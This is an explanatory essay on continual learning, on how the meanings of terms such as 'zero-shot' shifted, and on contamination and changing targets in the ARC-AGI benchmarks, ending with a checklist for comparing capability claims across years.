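Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that there should be no final model. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly larger and more complicated than any system that has to act in it. If so, no fixed set of weights can be good enough everywhere, however much data went into training, and a limited system does better if it keeps adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

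Suppose a delivery robot can store detailed knowledge of only ten streets in a city of a thousand. If it learns once and stops, it can know ten streets well or all of them badly. If it keeps learning, it can replace its knowledge of the streets it has left with knowledge of the ones it is about to enter. Forgetting is then often the right thing to do, so a test that penalised every loss of old knowledge would underrate the robot that keeps learning.

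The argument supports continual adjustment but doesn't establish where it should take place. The robot could keep a map of all thousand streets on a disk and load ten at a time into its context. That works for facts, which are easy to write down and look up. It may work less well for skills, such as handling the robot's own wheels as they wear out, and a system that never changes its weights is most likely to struggle with these.

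### Interference and cumulative learning

Lampinen thinks the field concentrated on a problem, catastrophic forgetting, that turned out to be the wrong one. Researchers mostly studied small models, sometimes with only a few layers, and larger models forget less. In wider networks, the changes that different tasks make to the weights overlap less. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and it helps more as models grow.

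His best evidence is that developers train language models in stages that use very different data. This wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. It also wouldn't work if the model suffered from *loss of plasticity*, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks. Standard techniques that keep a network's internal values and weights from growing too large reduce that problem.

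The evidence is limited, as Lampinen partly acknowledges, because developers arrange the stages so that the data changes gradually, and they often add methods that keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. A model that learns from use can't control what data it gets next. Interference has shrunk, but a careless update can still do a lot of damage, as SDFT did to the unchanged facts in the Wikipedia experiment.

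Lampinen thinks that what language models lack most is *cumulative learning*, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts will pick up a new one faster than a beginner, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, but they don't necessarily learn a new field as efficiently or reliably as that experience would suggest. They can often learn a task in context, but there is no general method for making what they learned available later. In the terms of the previous section, this is weak forward transfer, which a test that measures only forgetting would miss.

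Lampinen sees two ways forward. Developers might combine existing methods, so that a system writes notes, retrieves them when needed, and periodically trains on them. He thinks cost may be the main obstacle to this, though models of a given ability are getting smaller. Alternatively, the separation between context and weights may itself be the problem, and the solution would then look more like Nested Learning. He also cautions that continual learning may not be necessary for a given goal. A model can contribute to a branch of mathematics even if a mathematician would have learned the subject more efficiently.

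### Whether 2026 brought a solution

Amodei's suspicion that the problem is easier than it looks fits the first of Lampinen's two possibilities. If long contexts, notes and ordinary training are nearly enough, the remaining work is mostly engineering. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way during 2026.

Models got much better over the year at learning within a session. The best Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% in March to 81.2% in the December report, and a model with its reasoning preserved reached 100%. Anyone who would be satisfied by a system that learns an unfamiliar game as it plays can reasonably say that Douglas was right, at least for games of this kind.

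The evidence on learning that lasts is much weaker. The best normalised gain in the original Continual Learning Bench study was only about 25%, and no update method in the July comparison did well on every kind of change. Patel still describes developers as throwing away what their models learn on the job. By the stricter standard that learning must last, the published results from 2026 don't bear out the prediction.

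## How the names of a capability change, and how to compare claims across years

Whether Sholto Douglas was right about continual learning in 2026 depends partly on what he meant by the term. Claims made years apart are even harder to compare. A term can take on a new meaning, as "zero-shot" did, and researchers can give an old ability a new name. A test can also keep its name and questions but stop measuring what it used to once developers train on similar material.

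### How "zero-shot" changed its meaning

In 2009, Mark Palatucci and colleagues used the term "zero-shot learning" for training a classifier to recognise categories absent from its training examples. Their system used a brain scan to predict which word a person was thinking of, including words with no scans in its training data. It first estimated properties of the thing the person had in mind, then looked for a word with those properties.

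*Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (2013) applied the idea to photographs. The researchers trained a system on labelled pictures of some categories but held back others, such as cats and trucks. The system also had *word vectors*, which are embeddings of single words calculated from a large body of text, so it could match a picture from an unfamiliar category to the most suitable word. "Zero" therefore meant no labelled pictures of the held-back categories, though the text could mention them any number of times.

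OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 used "zero-shot" differently, for a prompt that contained an instruction and no worked examples. A "few-shot" prompt contained several examples. Both terms applied whether or not the task had appeared in training. A year later, OpenAI's paper on CLIP, an image model, used "zero-shot" for the model's performance on a data set when it had not trained on that data set's own training images.

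Later papers mixed the old and new meanings of "zero-shot". *A Zero-Shot Classification Approach for a Word-Guessing Challenge* (2022) defines the method as one that needs no further training, then gives its aim as classifying unseen classes. A model can easily classify without further training when it has already seen the classes. Wang, Pang and Lin (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Text Classifiers*, describe language models as able to predict "both seen and unseen classes". The 2013 paper describes its system in almost the same words, but its researchers had chosen which classes to leave out of training. Nobody outside OpenAI could sort the classes into seen and unseen for the GPT models that Wang and colleagues tested.

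The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps a strict definition, in which the model faces a new task that its developers had no information about. It warns that we can almost never guarantee that a benchmark meets this standard for a large language model.

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) shows why the difference matters. It compares three zero-shot models, which got no labelled examples, with two smaller models trained on labelled examples, at sorting descriptions of violent attacks by type. On bombings, the zero-shot model Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.95, and the trained models had 0.96 and 0.95. But on the category "Unknown", the zero-shot models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the trained models scored 0.65 and 0.61.

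Any large language model has learned from its training text what a bombing is. "Unknown" is a leftover category, and a model can learn its boundary only from the labellers' decisions. "Unknown" is therefore much closer to an unseen category in the 2009 sense than "bombing" is, and the zero-shot models failed on it. A person would also need the convention explained, so the failure is weak evidence of poor reasoning. But a reader who took "zero-shot" in its old sense would badly misread the 0.95.

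### How often models had seen the "unseen" concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, checked how new the concepts in zero-shot image tests were to the models. They collected 4,029 concepts, including objects, places and activities, from 27 evaluation data sets. They then searched the models' pretraining data for each concept, counting an image only if the concept appeared in both its caption and the tags a program gave it.

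Across ten CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of matching items and a and b are fitted values. Suppose a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after 100 training pictures and 50% of the time after 1,000. By this pattern, it would need 10,000 to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 70%.

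One possible explanation was that common concepts had more training pictures that looked like the test pictures. To check, Udandarao and colleagues took a set of 200 million items, removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures, and repeated the analysis with models trained on the rest. The pattern remained, and it also held when the pretraining data was entirely synthetic. Models, including those whose training data is secret, did much worse on a new test set of rare concepts.

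The researchers conclude that the high scores don't show zero-shot generalisation. Their evidence is strongest for the narrower point that many of the tested concepts were not new to the models. It is less certain that frequency alone caused the differences in performance, because rare concepts may also be harder. A particular species of bird, for example, appears less often than dogs in web pictures and is also harder to identify. For the image generators, the main measure was how attractive the pictures were, which is a poor guide to whether they showed the right thing.

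### What "continual learning" means to different people

"Continual learning" currently has several meanings. IBM's *What is continual learning?* defines it as training a model on new tasks in sequence while preserving those it learned before. Other people mean that a model's weights change as a result of its work for users. *Continual Learning Bench* counts any improvement from accumulated experience, including improvement from a longer prompt. The table applies each meaning to three cases.

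| Meaning | An assistant saves a note and uses it a week later | A developer retrains a model each month on users' sessions | A laboratory model trains on ten tasks in turn and keeps all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training without forgetting | No, because no training takes place | Only if the model keeps its old abilities | Yes |
| Weight updates from use | No | Yes | No, because the data did not come from use |
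| Any improvement with experience | Yes, if its work improves | Yes, if its work improves | Yes |

Whether even monthly retraining counts as continual learning is disputed. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* gives the hypothetical example of Anthropic collecting successful sessions from its coding tool and adding them to the fine-tuning data for each monthly release. The essay calls this idea tempting and sensible, but its title denies that it is continual learning. Low-rank adaptation also makes it harder to say whether a model's weights have changed. As Transformer explains, this technique adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, so the original weights stay fixed while the system as a whole gains new ones.

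"Continual learning" can also mean something close to long-term memory. *Continual Learning*, an essay on what AI still lacks, discusses a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Hendrycks and others that compares AI with people across a range of mental abilities. According to the essay, AI has made practically no progress on storing long-term memories. A system could improve on a measure of this ability by remembering its users' names, without getting better at any task.

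People also disagree about whether the term covers generalisation and *data efficiency*, the ability to learn from few examples. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists all three as separate problems. In an exchange on the same forum, one participant argued that AGI was far off because AI learns slowly and generalises badly. The participant cited AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and estimated that it needed over 2,500 times as much play as a human professional.

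Another participant replied that most of these objections amounted to a lack of continual learning, because current models learn once from a collected data set and then stop. The first participant quoted IBM's definition of the term, which doesn't mention data efficiency or generalisation, and argued that a system could learn continually and still be poor at both. The second participant asked how adapting to a changing situation with very little data could be anything other than continual learning.

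IBM's page gives each side some support. IBM writes that successful continual learning produces models that can generalise across changing distributions, and it lists small training data sets among the advantages. But it presents these as results of doing continual learning well, not as part of its definition.

The participant who separated the problems has the better argument about testing. A system that needs 10,000 examples of every new task but never forgets an old one would pass a test of learning and retention. Anyone using it in an office would still be disappointed, because offices rarely have that many examples of a task. This is probably why people include data efficiency in the term. A tester can satisfy both sides by reporting how many examples the system needed to reach a set score, how much it retained, and how well it did on unfamiliar tasks.

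### New names for similar abilities

"Lifelong learning" and "continual learning" usually mean the same thing, and IBM treats them as synonyms. Some researchers, including Geisa and colleagues in their theory of out-of-distribution learning, list them separately, so the choice of word doesn't reliably show which problem is meant. "Incremental learning" is often another synonym, but putting "task", "domain" or "class" in front of it specifies what changes between stages, which can move a score by 40 points or more. "Online" continual learning means that the system gets each item once, as it arrives, while other versions let it go over each batch many times.

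"Domain generalisation" is narrower than "OOD generalisation". It normally means that the task stays the same while the source of the data changes, as when a pneumonia classifier is used at a new hospital. Researchers often train on several known sources and test on another. OOD generalisation can also cover a change of task, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes as much harder in general. Using the broader name can therefore make the same result sound more impressive.

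"Few-shot", "in-context" and "meta-learning" overlap but answer different questions.

| Name | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning | The number of examples | Whether the weights change |
| In-context learning | The examples are in the model's input and the weights stay fixed | The number of examples |
| Meta-learning | Earlier training made the model quicker to learn new tasks | How it learns the new task |

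Learning from five labelled X-rays in a prompt is both few-shot and in-context. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the same five, the learning is few-shot but not in-context. Learning from 500 labelled X-rays in a long prompt is in-context but hardly few-shot. MAML, a meta-learning method, doesn't use a prompt. It searches for starting weights that let a model learn a new task in a few training steps.

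The GPT-3 paper treated pretraining as a form of meta-learning and the use of a prompt as in-context learning. It left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training. That question is still the main difficulty in interpreting a few-shot score.

### When a test stops being out of distribution

Hospital B's images stopped being out of distribution for the pneumonia classifier once its developer trained it on them. The same can happen to a public benchmark when developers train a model on it, even if its questions stay the same.

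The ARC-AGI series is the best-documented case. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which was later renamed ARC-AGI, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the official test set is hidden, so a memorised answer shouldn't help.

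The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers can get round the use of hidden test puzzles, deliberately or by accident. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and solves them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, the practice puzzles cover so many of the possibilities that little in the hidden puzzles is new.

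The foundation believes this has happened. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the benchmark's colour codes. The prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention colours or ARC-AGI, so the model must have learned the codes in training. But it could have learned them from online discussions of the public puzzles, which date back to 2019, so this doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of practice puzzles, or how much of its score came from familiarity.

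The winners of ARC Prize's 2025 competition trained their system on synthetic puzzles. It had four billion weights and reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version with the same format. A year later, the best competition entry scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Commercial models improved as well, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Either better reasoning or greater familiarity with this kind of puzzle would raise scores, and the scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

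The foundation concludes that hidden test sets should themselves be out of distribution from any public examples. For ARC-AGI-3, its designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions put together:

length(joint program) ≤ ½ [length(program 1) + length(program 2)].

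If two games each need a 200-line program, but a single 200-line program can solve both, the games share most of their logic. Excluding such pairs makes it harder to prepare for one game by practising another from the set. It can't keep the games new, though, because the check doesn't compare them with what developers later add to their training data.

### How ARC-AGI's stated target changed

The foundation has described the purpose of the series differently over time. The entries below for 2019 and March 2025 are retrospective descriptions from the foundation's 2026 paper. The December 2024 entry is from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, and the last is from ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra.

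| Date | Stated target |
|---|---|
| 2019 | How efficiently a system acquires new skills, tested by inferring a rule from a few examples |
| December 2024 | Generalisation to novel tasks, as opposed to tasks a system can prepare for |
| March 2025 | Deeper reasoning about static puzzles, with several steps and interacting rules |
| March 2026 | Exploring an unfamiliar game, modelling it, choosing goals and planning |
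| September 2026 | Under consideration for the next version: recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation |

In 2026, as in 2019, the foundation understood intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and it defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. But it had changed its view of what kind of task was a good test of that ability.

ARC Prize's descriptions of the older tests changed too. In 2024, Chollet and colleagues called ARC-AGI-1 the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world because it sought to measure the essence of intelligence. ARC Prize (2025) credited it with detecting the arrival of reasoning systems. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". The word "passive" became useful only once there was an interactive version to contrast them with. Someone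 who reads only the latest description might not realise that the older tests once seemed to measure much more.

### Moving the goalposts or improving the test

People sometimes attribute such changes to the *AI effect*, a tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Chess is the usual example. On this view, critics will always find a reason why the latest success doesn't count.

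ARC-AGI-3 gives this view some support. In spring 2026, Semafor reported the foundation's claims for the test in *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score in the Provider Adapter harness. According to TNW, OpenAI then concluded that AGI had arrived, but Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had also wrongly expected people to stay more efficient at the games, and in its paper it calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target".

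The headline about a warning of AGI went further than Chollet's claim in the same report. He said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize accepted in September that Astra had made such progress, but also wrote that it had warned at the launch against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

The timing also counts against the AI effect. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, dates the preview of ARC-AGI-3 to July 2025. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% later that year, and the best commercial system in the survey scored 54%. The foundation had therefore decided to test interactive learning well before AI mastered the static puzzles. The move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 fits the AI effect better, because the foundation released the second version in March 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first.

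The survey takes the more favourable view that each version addresses limitations revealed by progress on the previous one. A reader can judge such a claim by asking whether critics can name a flaw in the old test that would have mattered even if AI had failed it. The fact that AI can now pass the test is not such a flaw. ARC-AGI-1 did have one, because its public and hidden puzzles were similar enough that a developer could use the public ones to prepare for the hidden ones.

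However, the foundation's method makes a new gap likely. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the designers look for whatever AI still does badly. A low launch score shows that they found such a weakness, but not how many others remain. Under this approach, the best evidence for AGI would be that designers kept trying and could no longer find tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI. That standard is reasonable, but no single score can meet it, and it depends on how inventive the designers are.

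On balance, the ARC-AGI tests improved, and public claims about each one were sometimes too strong. A reader can compare two results without settling how much of the change was goalpost-moving, as long as the comparison doesn't rely on the names.

### A record for comparing claims

Before comparing claims, it helps to replace words such as "zero-shot" or "novel" with a record of what happened. Five entries cover most of what matters.

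- Model version: the exact model, its reasoning setting and the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had built by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.
- Data known to have been seen: what the developer has documented, what others have found, and what remains unknown.
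- What could change during the test: the weights, the context, saved files or nothing.
- Feedback: any worked examples, corrections, rewards or other responses the system received.
- Scoring: the formula, the test set and any human baseline.

Comparing scores without knowing the harness can be misleading. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 without stating the harness, while the December news report gave the same model 81.2% in the Standard harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that differ between developers, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

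Scoring rules can change under a fixed name as well. In March 2026, The Decoder described ARC-AGI-3's human baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median among players who completed the level. The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the second-best player needed 10 actions, the median player needed 14 and a model needed 100, the model would score 1% against the second-best player and about 2% against the median. The Decoder gave Opus 4.6's launch score as 0.25%, and ARC Prize's revised paper gives 0.50%. A change of baseline or a new run could explain the difference.

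The record also needs a date and a saved copy of the source. TNW cites Fortune's finding that five figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed after publication. The hallucination rate given for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on the same day, and later back to 4.2%.

The table applies the record to two claims about novel tasks. The first, from the ARC-AGI-3 paper, is that *test-time training*, in which a system briefly trains on each test task's examples before answering, reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. Chollet and colleagues give the best score that year as 55.5%, so it matters which entry a claim refers to. The second is that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3.

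| | 2024 claim: 53.5% | September 2026 claim: 62.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A competition entry built for ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6 Astra, a general model, at maximum effort in the Standard harness |
| Data known to have been seen | The benchmark's public training puzzles were available | Unknown, but 25 similar games were public |
| What could change | The weights, for each puzzle | The context, including notes the model kept |
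| Feedback | A few solved examples per puzzle | The game's response to every action, with no instructions |
| Scoring | Share of hidden puzzles solved | Number of actions compared with people's |

Every row differs, so the 9-point gap between the scores isn't meaningful. Comparing Astra's result with Opus 4.6's 0.50% on the same benchmark is much more informative. Both models played in the Standard harness, so Astra's higher score shows that it is far better at these games, though practice on the public games may have helped.

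Running Astra and the 2024 entry on new grid puzzles, with rules that differ from those in any public set, would be fairer than comparing their scores on ARC-AGI-1. *Results* lists 98.5% for the GPT-6 models on that test. Both ARC-AGI-1 scores count correct solutions to puzzles in the same format, but developers have had two more years to train on similar puzzles. If Astra scored 75% on the new puzzles and the 2024 entry scored 45%, Astra's lead would be 30 points, compared with 45 on ARC-AGI-1. If people found the two sets equally hard, the smaller lead would suggest that familiarity with the old puzzles had inflated Astra's advantage.
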